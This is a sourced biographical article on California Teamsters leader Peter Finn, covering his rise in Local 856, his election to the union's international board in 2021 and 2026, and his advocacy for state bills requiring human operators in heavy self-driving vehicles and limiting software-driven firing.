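# Peter Finn, Teamsters leader in California: union career and work on automation

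## From shop steward to head of the Northern California Teamsters

Peter Finn is a California labor leader who runs Teamsters Local 856, based in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco. He is also president of Teamsters Joint Council 7, which brings together the union's locals in Northern California, the Central Valley and northern Nevada, and co-chair of Teamsters California, the union's statewide political body. Teamsters' *Leadership*, the union's roster of national officers, lists him as a vice president at large of the International Brotherhood of Teamsters (the International).

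The Teamsters, founded in 1903, have about 1.4 million members. Truck drivers and warehouse workers are the best known, but Finn's local also includes hotel clerks, cannery workers and county prosecutors. Outside the union, Finn is known mostly for California campaigns to keep human operators in self-driving trucks and to regulate AI at work.

### The structure of the union

Teamsters belong first to a local, which bargains with employers, enforces its contracts and elects its own officers. Shop stewards represent colleagues at their own workplace. Business agents work for the local, and Finn wrote in *President’s Report* that they "do it all", from bargaining to answering members' everyday questions. The principal officer runs the local. In Local 856, that officer is called the Secretary-Treasurer and ranks above the local's president.

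Locals in the same region form a joint council. Joint Council 7 goes back to 1901, the year of a large teamsters' strike in San Francisco. According to the Online Archive of California, San Francisco's Local 85 and Oakland's Local 70 joined other Bay Area locals that year in a central organization, which became Joint Council 7 after the 1906 earthquake.

Delegates, rather than the rank and file, choose a joint council's board. In New York, the delegates are the elected leaders of the locals, and they elect a president and six other officers to four-year terms, according to Teamsters Joint Council 16's *New York City Teamsters Reelect Executive Board*. Joint Council 7's board has the same size and term, and its elections are sometimes uncontested. Teamsters Local 665's undated notice, *Delorio reelected to new 4 year term on the JC7 Executive Board*, reports that the whole board was returned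 by "white ballot" because nobody ran against it.

Much of a joint council's public work is political, and its positions can differ from the International's. In 2024 the International's leaders declined to endorse anyone for US president. Joint Council 7 and its Southern California counterpart, Joint Council 42, then endorsed Kamala Harris, KQED reported.

The Teamsters (2022) list Finn as a Western Region vice president on the International's General Executive Board for the 2022–2027 term. Vice presidents on the board represent either one region or the union at large. The board has money and authority that a single local lacks. In 2025, airline caterers from Local 2785 struck for 62 days at San Francisco's airport over health care costs, and their principal officer partly credited the outcome to enhanced strike benefits that the board had approved (Teamsters Joint Council 7, *Local 2785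 members prevail after 62-day strike*, 2025).

### Local 856 under Finn

The only source for Finn's early career is the union's own biography, Teamsters' *Peter Finn*. It describes Finn as coming from a union family, with a grandfather who was a rank-and-file Teamster. Finn joined Local 856 in San Francisco and became a shop steward there "more than 20 years ago". The biography is undated but mentions an event from March 2022, so Finn probably started around 2000 or a little earlier. Finn later became a business agent, then vice president of the local, and in 2013 its Secretary-Treasurer and principal officer.

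The local was by then more than sixty years old. Tax data in Cause IQ's *Teamsters 856* date it to 1949 and include an older name, Freight Checkers, Clerical, which suggests that it started with office and dock workers. In 2023 it had 44 employees and revenue of $11.5 million. The biography lists current members in airlines, the public sector, health care, hospitality, freight, package delivery and food processing. Marin County's *Labor Unions and Associations* confirms a small part of this list, naming Local 856 as the union for the county's probation workers and deputy district attorneys.

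Finn's role is clearest in a few campaigns among public employees and hotel workers. In February 2016, workers in three bargaining units of Contra Costa County, east of San Francisco Bay, voted heavily for the Teamsters, with turnout above two-thirds. Finn called the result "a loud statement that things need to change at the county", and the Teamsters (2016) announced that he would chair the contract talks for all three units. In a later round of talks, more than 2,100 county workers averted a strike by ratifying a two-year agreement with raises, employer-paid medical coverage and a salary study, according to Teamsters Joint Council 7's *News and Press*.

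A second drive followed in the neighboring West Contra Costa Unified School District, where non-teaching staff voted by mail over about a month in 2017 on joining Local 856. State labor officials hosted the count on June 15, and the vote added a unit of more than 1,800 people to the local. In Teamsters Local 856's *West Contra Costa School District Workers Join Teamsters* (2017), Finn promised to press for "fairness and respect on the job". A year later, 99% of those voting accepted the first contract, according to Teamsters Joint Council 7's *Local 856*.

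According to the same page, Finn and Mike Lagomarsino, then the local's president, jointly led the negotiations for a contract at 23 San Francisco hotels, including the Fairmont and the Palace. The contract covered more than 1,000 workers in reservations, front desk, concierge and accounting jobs.

### Where the new members came from

The biography claims that under Finn's leadership Local 856 "more than doubled in size to over 17,000 members strong". If so, it had at most about 8,500 members in 2013. The union gives no starting figure, but its dated announcements show roughly how the local has grown since then.

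In October 2017, the Teamsters reported that the local had over 12,000 workers, 7,000 of them public employees (Teamsters 2017). That implies a gain of roughly 3,500 in Finn's first four years. The Contra Costa County and school district votes could account for all of this growth, because the two groups total about 3,900 people if the county units were as large in 2016 as they were at the time of the later contract.

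By March 2020 the total had jumped to over 17,000, according to the Teamsters (2020). The number of public employees had barely changed, at "over 7,000", so nearly all of the roughly 5,000 additional members must have come from private employers. Most of them probably came from Teamsters Local 601, a Central Valley local that included cannery workers, though no figure for its size at the time is available here. Its members voted 90% in favor of merging into Local 856. The merger took effect on August 1, most likely in 2019, and created a food processing division with its own rank-and-file board.

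The members of Local 601 had a choice about the merger. According to *Merger Mayhem*, by the reform caucus Teamsters for a Democratic Union, the union's constitution requires a vote of the merging local's members unless the local can no longer function or faces an emergency. A merger makes Local 856 bigger but doesn't add members to the union as a whole, because the people who move are already Teamsters.

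Affiliations are a third source of growth. Here an existing association of employees joins the local as a body, and most of the groups were small:

- more than 300 Marin County professionals in 2017
- 135 city employees in Santa Rosa in 2020
- 70 firefighters in San Mateo County, whose vote Teamsters Local 856 (2021) announced
- 500 San Francisco prosecutors, public defenders and city attorneys in January 2024

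Affiliation can be hard to distinguish from organizing. When Alameda County's deputy district attorneys affiliated in March 2020, their association was new and they had never had a union or a contract, the Teamsters (2020) reported, so this was effectively new organizing. The union also seems to count the two together. In July 2020 the Teamsters (2020) credited Local 856 with more than 300 newly organized workers that year, which probably includes the Santa Rosa group.

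By this calculation, the merger accounted for somewhat more than half of the growth to 17,000, the two big public-sector votes accounted for most of the rest, and affiliations added several hundred people. In January 2024, the Teamsters (2024) described Local 856 as a "20,000-member" local, about 3,000 above the 2020 figure. The additions announced in between, such as three American Red Cross units in autumn 2023, look too small to explain the increase.

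All of these totals are the union's own round numbers, and some were clearly out of date when it used them. The 17,000 figure appears unchanged in March 2020, in February 2021 and in a biography from 2022 or later. A more reliable source is the LM-2, a financial report that most locals file each year with the US Department of Labor and that includes a membership count, according to TDU's *Latest Union Financial Reports Available Online*. Local 856's reports for 2013, 2018 and 2019 would show whether its membership doubled and how large the merger was. The tax data can't be used for this because they don't include an annual membership count.

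Local 856's organizing record earned it recognition inside the union. Shortly before becoming the International's general president, Sean O'Brien picked the local's organizing director, Chris Rosell, to run organizing for the whole union, according to TDU's *O’Brien Announces Early Leadership Appointments*.

### President of Joint Council 7

Finn was the third president of Joint Council 7 in about two years. Its longtime leader, Rome Aloise, resigned effective January 30, 2022. By then he had been found guilty on all three counts in an internal union disciplinary case, according to TDU's *Reports from the Independent anti-corruption Officers*. The council announced its *New JC7 leadership team* (2022) on the day his resignation took effect.

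The new president was Jason Rabinowitz, a former union lawyer who ran Local 2010, which represents staff at California's public universities. He was elected, according to Teamsters Local 2010's *Local 2010 Secretary-Treasurer elected President of Joint Council 7!*, and took over a council of 20 locals and more than 100,000 members.

Finn took over as president of Joint Council 7 between the autumn of 2023 and February 2024. Rabinowitz still appears as president in the council's newspaper for the last quarter of 2023, in a report by Teamsters Joint Council 7 (2023) on a rally in Sacramento. Teamsters Local 856's *Mobile Collections Workers Are the Latest to Join Local 856* (2023), dated November 6, lists Finn only as head of the local and international vice president. This is weaker evidence that he did not yet lead the council, since a local may simply leave out a regional post. In February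 2024, the Teamsters introduced Finn as president of Joint Council 7 at the launch of a bill on self-driving trucks. The announcement does not cover how he got the job, so it is unclear whether the delegates voted or the board filled a vacancy.

As president of Joint Council 7, Finn spoke publicly on issues beyond Local 856's contracts. In spring 2024 he spoke for the council when San Francisco began to require public review of new warehouses for e-commerce companies such as Amazon. A coalition of unions, environmentalists and community groups had pushed for the rule, and Finn credited the leaders of the city's locals in the council's *Teamster News*. In June 2025 he presided over the delegates' meeting at the council's annual seminar, which nearly 300 Teamsters attended. The same month he and Chris Griswold, president of Joint Council 42, jointly condemned the immigration raids in Los Angeles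 and the arrest there of David Huerta, the head of SEIU California.

### Teamsters California

In August 2025 the two joint councils launched Teamsters California, with Finn and Griswold as co-chairs. The Teamsters (2025) described it as "a statewide public policy and member mobilization campaign". It is a political alliance, and the locals still bargain the contracts. Finn said at the launch that it would "lead the fight at the state capitol and the ballot box", and named "Big Tech greed" as a target. Teamsters Local 572's *Introducing Teamsters California* described the purpose to its members in similar terms, contrasting good jobs and fair wages with technology companies that eliminate jobs.

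Its first task was the 2026 state election. A shared endorsement carries more weight than two that might conflict. In early September 2025, representatives of the locals met the candidates in Sacramento for the two councils' first joint interviews for statewide office. Within days, Finn and Griswold backed Katie Porter for governor in a published statement (Teamsters, 2025).

Teamsters California says it represents 250,000 workers. KQED puts the two councils' combined membership at about 300,000, but they also cover Nevada, Hawaii, Guam and Saipan. Griswold was co-chair only briefly. Victor Mineros became president of Teamsters Joint Council 42 on January 2, apparently in 2026, and Finn also got a new counterpart in the statewide body.

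### Posts and dates

The union's biography is the only source for Finn's family background and for several entries below: Finn's years as steward, business agent and vice president of the local, the year 2013, the trust fund seat and the food processing appointment. Other records confirm that Finn was principal officer by February 2016.

| Post | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Member and shop steward, Local 856 | From about 2000 or earlier | Teamsters biography |
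| Business agent, then vice president, Local 856 | Before 2013 | Teamsters biography |
| Secretary-Treasurer and principal officer, Local 856 | Since 2013 | Teamsters biography; in office by 2016, Teamsters |
| Trustee, Local 856 Health and Welfare Trust Fund | No dates given | Teamsters biography |
| Western Region vice president, the International | Sworn in March 22, 2022 | Teamsters biography; Teamsters board list |
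| Director, Teamsters Food Processing Division | Appointed in 2022 | Teamsters biography |
| President, Joint Council 7 | Since late 2023 or early 2024 | Teamsters release, February 2024 |
| Co-chair, Teamsters California | Since August 2025 | Teamsters launch release |
| Vice president at large, the International | By August 2026 | Teamsters officer list |

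## Election to the Teamsters' international board in 2021 and 2026

Finn has twice won a seat on the Teamsters' General Executive Board. In 2021, nearly 25,000 members in the western United States voted for him when he ran on an opposition slate that took control of the union. In 2026, he won a second term without a members' vote because no rival had enough support among the convention delegates.

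### How the union elects its international officers

The Teamsters elect their international officers every five years. Each local first elects delegates to an international convention, with larger locals sending more. The convention then nominates candidates for 27 leadership posts, according to *What You Need to Know About the IBT Convention*, a guide by the reform caucus Teamsters for Democratic Union (TDU). Nominees who get at least 5% of the delegates' votes in a secret ballot go before the whole membership, which votes by secret mail ballot (Teamsters, 2021). If no more candidates reach 5% than there are seats, those candidates win without a membership vote.

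Members everywhere, including in Canada, vote on the seven at-large vice presidents. Only members in the Western Region vote on its four regional vice presidents. The 5% rule also distinguishes between at-large and regional seats, because the union's election supervisor applies it to the "relevant delegate pool", according to the Office of the Election Supervisor's *Results of Convention Nomination Voting* (2026).

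Candidates can also gather signatures before the convention, and those who get them from 2.5% of the members eligible to vote for an office may publish campaign literature in the union's magazine, according to the Teamsters (2026). They still need the delegates' votes to get on the ballot.

### The 2021 election

Finn's 2021 slate brought together two former opponents, Sean O'Brien, who ran for general president, and Fred Zuckerman, who ran for general secretary-treasurer, the second-highest office. In the 2016 election O'Brien, the head of Boston's Local 25, had run with James P. Hoffa, the union's general president, against a reform group called Teamsters United. Zuckerman, of Local 89 in Louisville, was one of that group's leaders. Teamsters for a Democratic Union (2018) reported that O'Brien later approached the group about working together on contract talks with UPS, and that Zuckerman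 agreed to join forces for 2021.

The slate's main promises concerned UPS, the package carrier. Teamsters Local 804, a New York local whose president was on the slate, listed them after the election: stand up to the company, enforce the contract, raise part-time pay and give the lower-paid "22.4" drivers the status of regular drivers. The list doesn't mention automation. The slate also promised more organizing at Amazon. In TDU's *Teamsters United Slate Adds Nine New Candidates*, Willie Ford, a trustee candidate on the slate, spoke of putting "an end to givebacks", meaning concessions to employers.

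The other slate had Steve Vairma for general president and Ron Herrera for general secretary-treasurer. TDU, which was campaigning for Vairma's opponent, O'Brien, described the slate in *O'Brien-Zuckerman and Vairma-Herrera Add More Candidates* as "engineered by" Hoffa, who was leaving office, and Rome Aloise. Vairma's pitch, which the Teamsters (2021) printed with the other campaign literature, stressed experience and integrity, calling him a "seasoned negotiator" who ran a clean local.

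By joining O'Brien, Finn went against the leadership of Joint Council 7. Aloise was still its president, and one of Vairma's four candidates in the West was Jason Rabinowitz, who became the council's next president. It is unclear why Finn sided with O'Brien. The union's biography of him does not mention the campaign.

O'Brien won by 115,573 votes to 57,983, almost exactly two to one, according to the Office of the Election Supervisor's *Election Results* (2021). The West was the closest of the four US regions. O'Brien took 57% there, compared with 71% to 75% in the other three, while Canada went heavily for Vairma. Even so, all four of the slate's candidates for Western vice president won:

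| Candidate | Slate | Votes in the Western Region |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsay Dougherty | O'Brien-Zuckerman | 25,317 |
| Rick Hicks | O'Brien-Zuckerman | 24,941 |
| Mark Davison | O'Brien-Zuckerman | 24,914 |
| Peter Finn | O'Brien-Zuckerman | 24,860 |
| Karla Schumann | Vairma | 19,517 |
| Eric Tate | Vairma | 19,251 |
| Jason Rabinowitz | Vairma | 19,018 |
| John Scearcy | Vairma | 18,908 |

Finn had the lowest total of the four winners, but was only 457 votes behind Dougherty and 5,343 ahead of Schumann, the losing candidate with the most votes. Most members evidently voted for a whole slate, so these totals are a poor measure of Finn's personal following.

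TDU's *It's a Sweep! The West Goes for Teamsters United* attributes the result partly to turnout. It claims that the slate's candidates won at least 90% of the vote in their own locals and had higher turnout there than Vairma's candidates had in theirs. It gives no separate figure for Local 856. It also credits rank-and-file campaigners with winning several locals whose officers backed Vairma, including Local 315 in the Bay Area and Local 439 in Stockton.

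The new board, Finn included, took the oath on March 22, 2022, for a five-year term, Teamsters Local 986 (2022) reported.

### From food processing to public services

On the same day, Finn became director of the union's Food Processing Division. National divisions bring together members from different locals who work in the same industry. This one covers tens of thousands of production line workers, mechanics, forklift drivers and machine operators who handle meat, dairy, vegetables, fruit and grain, according to the Teamsters' *Food Processing Division*.

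As director, Finn worked on legislation and organizing. In March 2022, he testified before the California Senate's agriculture committee in support of SB 1308, a "Buy American" bill that would have barred public schools from buying foreign food products unless the price difference was at least 25%. Finn argued that when schools buy imported food, "California loses good union jobs" (Teamsters, 2022).

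Within about a month in autumn 2023, the division held a national meeting on the cannabis industry in Washington, D.C., and courses in Nashville and Seattle that trained members as organizers. In the Teamsters' *Food Processing Division Holds Strategic Trainings* (2023), Finn described the events as part of a long-term plan to add "thousands of new members".

Finn no longer directs that division. Its director is now Jesse Case, apparently the same man who ran for Central Region vice president on Vairma's slate in 2021. Finn now directs the much larger Public Services and Health Care Division, with Greg Floyd of New York's Local 237 as assistant director. The division has more than 250,000 members, including school and city employees, firefighters, and hospital and blood bank staff, according to the Teamsters' *Public Services and Health Care Division*. The post is closer to Finn's earlier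 work with public employees at Local 856.

Finn took over the division after November 2023 and before the winter 2025 issue of the union's magazine, in which the O'Brien-Zuckerman slate calls Finn the division's director in its campaign pages. The slate also praises Finn's "forward-thinking leadership" and points to 10,000 nurses at Corewell Health in Michigan who joined the union in 2024. The election supervisor does not review this campaign material. The slate does not say when Finn became director, so Finn's part in the Michigan drive is uncertain.

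### The move to an at-large seat

When the slate first announced its candidates for 2026, Finn was running for another term in the Western Region. TDU's *Teamsters United Slate Announced for 2026 IBT Election* listed him there with Davison, Victor Mineros and Schumann, the former Vairma candidate. It listed Chris Griswold, Finn's co-chair at Teamsters California, for an at-large seat.

By the June 2026 convention, Finn was a candidate for vice president at large, Griswold was no longer on the slate, and Hicks had joined the Western candidates. The other six at-large candidates were the same as before.

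Finn also changed seats on the current board, whose term runs until 2027. The union's list of officers from August 2026 has Finn at large, with Davison, Hicks, Mineros and Schumann in the four Western seats. Two changes on the board in late 2025 have known dates:

- Griswold left an at-large seat on November 4, 2025. TDU's *Former IBT Vice President Charged with Corruption* reported that O'Brien and Zuckerman had pressed Griswold to resign over spending at Local 986. The union's independent investigator later accused Griswold, in an internal disciplinary case, of charging at least $51,000 in unauthorized expenses to a union credit card.
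- Schumann took the oath as a Western Region vice president on December 2, 2025, according to Teamsters' *Karla Schumann*.

Neither account mentions Finn. The union's biography lists him as vice president at large but describes only his 2022 oath for the Western Region, so it is unknown when or why he changed positions.

Other board members have changed seats between elections. TDU's *Changes at the Teamsters General Executive Board* reports that Dougherty moved from a Western seat to an at-large one at a board meeting where Mineros took the oath for the Western Region. In that case there was a stated vacancy, because Joan Corey had resigned as an at-large vice president to work on a union program.

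### The 2026 election

The slate's 2026 platform had a plank called "Protect Jobs from AI", in which the slate promised to demand "guarantees in every contract" against the threat of automation. Finn ran on this platform, but the wording is the slate's, and the passage about him in its campaign pages covers contracts and organizing without mentioning AI. The same pages credit Dougherty, who heads the union's film and television division, with protecting jobs from AI.

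The opposition ran to O'Brien's left, with Richard Hooker Jr., from a Philadelphia local, for general president and John Palmer for general secretary-treasurer. Palmer had won an at-large seat on O'Brien's slate in 2021. O'Brien had meanwhile worked closely with the Trump administration and the Republican Party, according to Bloomberg Law's *Teamsters Re-Elect Trump Ally O'Brien as General President* (2026). Finn stayed on O'Brien's slate, although Joint Council 7 had endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024.

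Delegates voted on June 16, 2026, at Caesars Palace in Las Vegas. According to Bloomberg Law, 1,572 delegates attended and Hooker received 46 votes, or 2.9%, which was below the 5% threshold. The official count was slightly different, with 1,570 delegates eligible to vote and 1,568 voting, according to the Office of the Election Supervisor's *Battiste & Fearless Slate, 2026 ESD 123* (2026). By either count, Hooker needed 79 votes and was 33 short.

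None of the opposition's other candidates reached 5% either. Finn was one of only seven candidates who qualified for the seven at-large seats, so there was no members' ballot. The 2021 ballot for Finn's seat was open only to members in the West, so the union's full membership has never voted on Finn's candidacy.

Marianna Battiste, a candidate on the opposition's Fearless Slate, filed a protest that night, arguing that O'Brien's supporters had intimidated delegates on their way to vote and misled them with sample ballots already marked for his slate. The election supervisor found that about six supporters had slowed foot traffic near the escalators for less than five minutes, but found no evidence of threats. Every page of the sample ballots was labeled as a sample. The supervisor denied the protest on September 9, adding that the conduct could not have changed the result.

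The union presented the outcome as an endorsement, writing of "renewing a mandate" in its announcement, *O'Brien, Zuckerman Reelected to Second Five-Year Term*, which Teamsters Local 633 published. O'Brien said the victory "belongs to rank-and-file Teamsters" and cited more than 100,000 newly organized members and a record contract for 340,000 workers at UPS. BLET, which represents the union's locomotive engineers, called the reelection of a whole slate without a members' ballot "a first in Teamster history" in *O'Brien-Zuckerman win historic reelection; Teamsters organize 100,000 new members in four years*.

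TDU, which had endorsed the slate, defended the threshold as a fair test of support. TDU's *XXXI Teamsters Convention Wrap-Up* said opposition candidates could get a copy of the membership list and campaign in employers' parking lots, but "did not do any of the work" needed to get on the ballot. It added that this was the first time since members won the right to vote in 1989 that no opponent had reached 5%.

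Critics on the left were mainly concerned with members' right to vote for top officers. That right came from a settlement in a federal racketeering case against the union, and TDU had long treated it as a signature achievement. In *Teamsters for a Democratic Union helps return far-right Teamsters general president*, the World Socialist Web Site objected that 1.3 million Teamsters "were denied the right to vote on the top offices". It also quoted an old TDU warning that a higher threshold would be the easiest way to stop most Teamster elections. The site also disputed O'Brien's record at UPS, pointing to 48,000 jobs the company cut in 2025.

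The delegates' vote doesn't establish how popular the slate was among members. Hooker fell far short of a fairly low threshold, which suggests a weak campaign or little organized support. But a third of those who voted in 2021 chose the losing slate, and some of its candidates, including Schumann and Thomas Gesualdi of New York, have since joined O'Brien's slate. Members who still opposed the leadership could show it in 2026 only through their choice of delegates.

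Finn and the other winners are due to take the oath in March 2027 for a term that runs until 2032. The convention also changed the rules so that board members lose pay in proportion to the meetings they miss without an excuse.

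## California bills on driverless trucks and AI at work, 2023 to 2026

From 2023 to 2025, the Teamsters backed three California bills that would have required a human operator in certain self-driving vehicles. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed two of them, and the third stalled in the state Senate. Finn spoke publicly for both vetoed bills, and by 2026 he was also warning more broadly about AI and job losses. That September, Newsom signed a bill that bars employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline workers.

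| Bill | Main requirement | Assembly | Senate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 (2023) | Human operator in self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds | 69–4 | 36–2 | Veto, September 22, 2023 |
| AB 2286 (2024) | Same as AB 316 | 63–4, then 70–1 | 31–3 | Veto, September 27, 2024 |
| AB 3061 (2024) | Public reports of incidents involving self-driving vehicles | 61–3, then 65–4 | 31–7 | Veto, September 27, 2024 |
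| AB 33 (2025) | Human operator in self-driving delivery vehicles | 57–7 | No floor vote in 2025 | Senate inactive file, September 9, 2025 |
| SB 7 (2025) | Human oversight when software helps fire or discipline workers | 45–17 | 28–9 | Veto, October 13, 2025 |
| SB 947 (2026) | Narrower version of SB 7 | 53–14 | 28–10 | Law, September 30, 2026 |

Where the table shows two Assembly votes, the second approved the Senate's amendments.

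### AB 316 and the first veto

Within a year of joining the union's board, Finn spoke at a rally for Assembly Bill 316 at the state capitol. The two California joint councils and the California Labor Federation held the rally at the end of January 2023. According to the Teamsters, Finn told the crowd that big corporations wanted autonomous vehicles "for one reason only, and that is greed", and accused them of trying to "outsource driver jobs to robots".

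The union published only two sentences of Finn's remarks, which were only about jobs and profits. Several other speakers put more emphasis on safety. Two drivers from Local 315 described helping people at crashes and car fires, which they said a machine could not do. Jason Rabinowitz, then president of Joint Council 7, said the union was familiar with technology but had always demanded protection for jobs and safety.

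The rally came right after a workshop the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) held on January 27. The DMV already let companies test and deploy lighter self-driving vehicles, some with nobody inside, but its rules excluded vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. The workshop was an early step toward changing that. The union expected the DMV to allow heavy self-driving vehicles on the road, possibly within a year, without asking the Legislature.

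AB 316 would have put a safety requirement into law before the DMV acted. Any self-driving vehicle over the weight limit would have needed a "human safety operator" inside whenever it was on a public road, whether for testing, freight or passengers. The operator would have had to be trained to run the vehicle and shut it off, and to meet the normal federal and state qualifications for driving it, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 316* (2023). The bill covered vehicles from UPS delivery vans to the largest trucks, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Bill requiring human drivers for self-driving trucks vetoed* (2023). Its lead author was Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, a Democratic Assembly member from Winters, and its co-authors included Tom Lackey, a Republican who had spent almost 30 years in the California Highway Patrol.

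The bill originally contained little besides the operator requirement. Lawmakers later added a way to end that requirement. The DMV would report on safety and jobs by January 1, 2029, or five years after testing began, whichever came later, and the Legislature would then hold a hearing. Trucking Dive reported that a year after that, the DMV could permit driverless trucks if lawmakers and the governor approved. On that schedule, no company could have put driverless heavy trucks into service in California before 2030.

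The bill passed both houses easily, as Plural Policy's *AB 316* shows. Governor Newsom's business development office opposed it, arguing that it would hurt the state's competitiveness and undermine existing oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bill mandating humans behind the wheel of driverless trucks* (2023). Hundreds of truck drivers and other supporters rallied at the capitol on September 19 to press Newsom to sign the bill, but he vetoed it three days later.

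In *AB 316 Veto Message*, Newsom (2023) called the bill unnecessary. He wrote that a 2012 law had already given the DMV authority over self-driving vehicles, that the department could suspend or revoke permits to protect the public, and that it would soon publish draft rules for heavy vehicles. He also ordered the state's labor agency to work with unions, companies and others on ways to soften the effect on employment.

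Lawmakers can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. AB 316 had passed by more than that, but they held no override vote by the March 3, 2024 deadline.

### From robotaxis to heavy trucks

In early October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco suffered life-threatening injuries under a self-driving taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. In a Teamsters (2023) statement, Finn acknowledged that much about the incident was still unknown but questioned Cruise's denial of responsibility.

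Another vehicle had hit the pedestrian first. The Cruise car stopped, then started again and drove over her. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2286* (2024), the DMV suspended Cruise's permit 24 days later, after learning that the video the company had shown it ended right after the first crash. Finn's doubts about the company's account were reasonable.

The accident became part of Finn's case for AB 2286, Aguiar-Curry's second attempt at the operator rule. At the bill's launch in February 2024, Finn said that "small robotaxis" had injured pedestrians and kept first responders from doing their jobs. According to the Teamsters, he argued that California could not allow driverless vehicles "weighing ten times that" without an operator. The weight comparison fits a tractor-trailer, which can weigh 80,000 pounds, but the bill also covered delivery vans just over its 10,000-pound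 threshold.

Finn's argument is stronger on how much harm a failure could do than on how often failures would happen. A heavy truck does more damage in a crash, which is why the DMV had excluded such vehicles. But most of the robotaxi incidents happened on crowded San Francisco streets, while the DMV's later draft rules limited heavy vehicles to roads with speed limits of 50 miles per hour or more, where a truck meets fewer pedestrians but has less time to react. Robotaxi accidents are weak evidence of how a different company's truck would perform on those roads.

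AB 2286 was nearly identical to AB 316 but moved the DMV's report back to 2030. It reached Newsom in September with Assembly member Matt Haney's AB 3061, which would have made companies publicly report collisions, traffic violations and other incidents. AB 3061 addressed a gap in the DMV's rules, which required collision reports for vehicles with a testing permit but not for those with a deployment permit, including the Cruise taxis that had been blocking San Francisco streets.

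The Assembly approved the final version of AB 2286 by 70–1 on August 29, according to Plural Policy's *AB 2286*. It had approved AB 3061 by 65–4 a day earlier, and the Senate's vote on that bill was 31–7, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The Teamsters announced in August that the Assembly had passed the two bills by 31–3 and 30–7. The first figure is the Senate's vote on AB 2286, and the second is close to the Senate's vote on AB 3061.

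Finn said in the same announcement that the operator bill had passed "with over 90 percent support". That is correct if only lawmakers who voted are counted. Support in the two final votes was about 85% if those who didn't vote are included.

Newsom vetoed both bills on September 27, 2024. In *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024), he relied less on the DMV's general powers than he had a year earlier and more on what other states were doing. He wrote that 35 jurisdictions, including Texas, Arizona and Nevada, had authorized testing of heavy self-driving vehicles, and that California was the only state to actively prohibit them. The DMV, not the Legislature, had imposed that prohibition through its own rules.

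By then the DMV had also published draft rules, which Newsom called the most comprehensive in the country. They excluded passengers and hazardous materials and required companies to move to driverless operation in phases. Newsom also said his office had offered several rounds of amendments to AB 2286, which the other side had not accepted. He did not describe the amendments, so it's hard to judge how close the two sides came to agreement.

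When GM stopped funding Cruise in December 2024, Finn said the company was "finally acknowledging" that robotaxis were unsafe, in a statement carried by The Auto Channel's *Teamsters Speak Up About Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Development* (2024). The decision is weak evidence that robotaxis were unsafe, because a company can also give up a business that costs too much.

Aguiar-Curry's third bill, AB 33, would have banned self-driving vehicles from delivering commercial goods to homes and businesses without a human operator. The Assembly passed it in May 2025. The Office of Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry's *California Assembly Passes AB 33 with Bipartisan Support* quotes a Teamsters officer, Chris Griswold, but not Finn. The Senate moved the bill to its inactive file on September 9, according to LegiScan's *CA AB33*. The California Air Resources Board's *Assembly Bill 33 (Aguiar-Curry,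 Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists it as a two-year bill, which lawmakers could take up again in 2026.

### The dispute over the truck bills

Supporters and opponents both claimed that their position was the safer one. In 2023, the Assembly committee thought it was unclear whether self-driving vehicles were safer than human drivers. According to a RAND Corporation report the committee cited, finding out could take decades, because human drivers have only about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Opponents answered that the self-driving cars already on the road had caused few serious accidents compared with human drivers.

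For trucks, the best safety argument for automation is faster braking. In 63% of fatal crashes involving large trucks, the critical event was another vehicle, a person, an animal or an object in the truck's lane. But automatic emergency braking can provide some of this benefit with a driver still in the cab. The committee cited a federal study in which it cut injury crashes by 54%. A driver can also put out a fire or help after a crash, as the Teamsters members said at the 2023 rally.

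Lorena Gonzalez, the head of the California Labor Federation, said that removing drivers would eliminate 250,000 jobs in the state. Teamsters officials put the number of commercial truck drivers in California at about 200,000, so Gonzalez's figure must include other jobs or be too high.

A study from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which opposed AB 316, estimated that full adoption of driverless trucks would put about 461,000 long-distance drivers at risk, apparently across the whole country. It forecast that layoffs would come slowly and that drivers would find work on shorter routes. It also forecast 2,400 new jobs in California and at least $6.5 billion for the state's economy. The committee cited research suggesting that moving to shorter routes would be harder, since 40% of the long-haul workers interviewed lived in rural areas.

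Industry groups also objected to the operator rule in AB 316, calling the bill a "one-size-fits all technology ban". Senator Steve Glazer, a Democrat who cast one of the two Senate votes against it, said it was like demanding that people use typewriters. Aguiar-Curry replied in 2024 that her bill explicitly allowed testing and deployment with an operator aboard. She said that by the industry's logic, the industry itself wanted "a ban on humans in trucks".

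Aguiar-Curry was right that the bills allowed the technology, but heavy self-driving vehicles would still have been barred from public roads, even with a driver aboard, until the DMV changed its rules. The critics had a point about the economics. Research the committee cited put labor at roughly 40% of the cost of trucking, so a company that must pay an operator gives up much of the saving. For a business built on driverless freight, the operator requirement would have worked much like a ban until the 2030s. Glazer's comparison with typewriters leaves out the danger trucks pose to other people, though he also said that nobody wants unsafe trucks on the road.

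The committee thought the underlying question was whether lawmakers should trust the DMV to decide when a heavy vehicle no longer needs a human operator. The industry groups wanted to leave that decision to the DMV and the Highway Patrol, which they described as experienced safety regulators. Several legislators said during the Senate debate that they didn't trust the DMV to make it.

The DMV's record gave them some reason. By March 2023 it had never suspended a permit over a vehicle's performance, despite a crash that led to a recall and an incident in which at least five cars stopped for hours. It had even expanded Cruise's operating hours. The DMV did suspend Cruise that October, but only after a serious injury and an incomplete video.

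When the DMV issued its rules for heavy driverless trucks in 2026, Finn and Victor Mineros, the co-chairs of Teamsters California, said that the Legislature should decide on such a sweeping change "out in the open", according to Used Car News' *Union Group Slams Truck Regulations*.

### Finn on AI and jobs

Finn wrote in *AI Policy and Implementation Must Be Worker First* that the union does not oppose technology that "enhances work, makes work safer, or creates new jobs". He promised to fight employers who use it to get rid of workers, and gave autonomous vehicles as his example. By this standard, automatic braking that helps a driver would be acceptable, but not a truck that replaces the driver. In another column, *AI policy must put workers first*, which he signed as president of Joint Council 7, Finn called for legislation with "responsible guardrails" on AI and for middle-class workers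 to share in its benefits.

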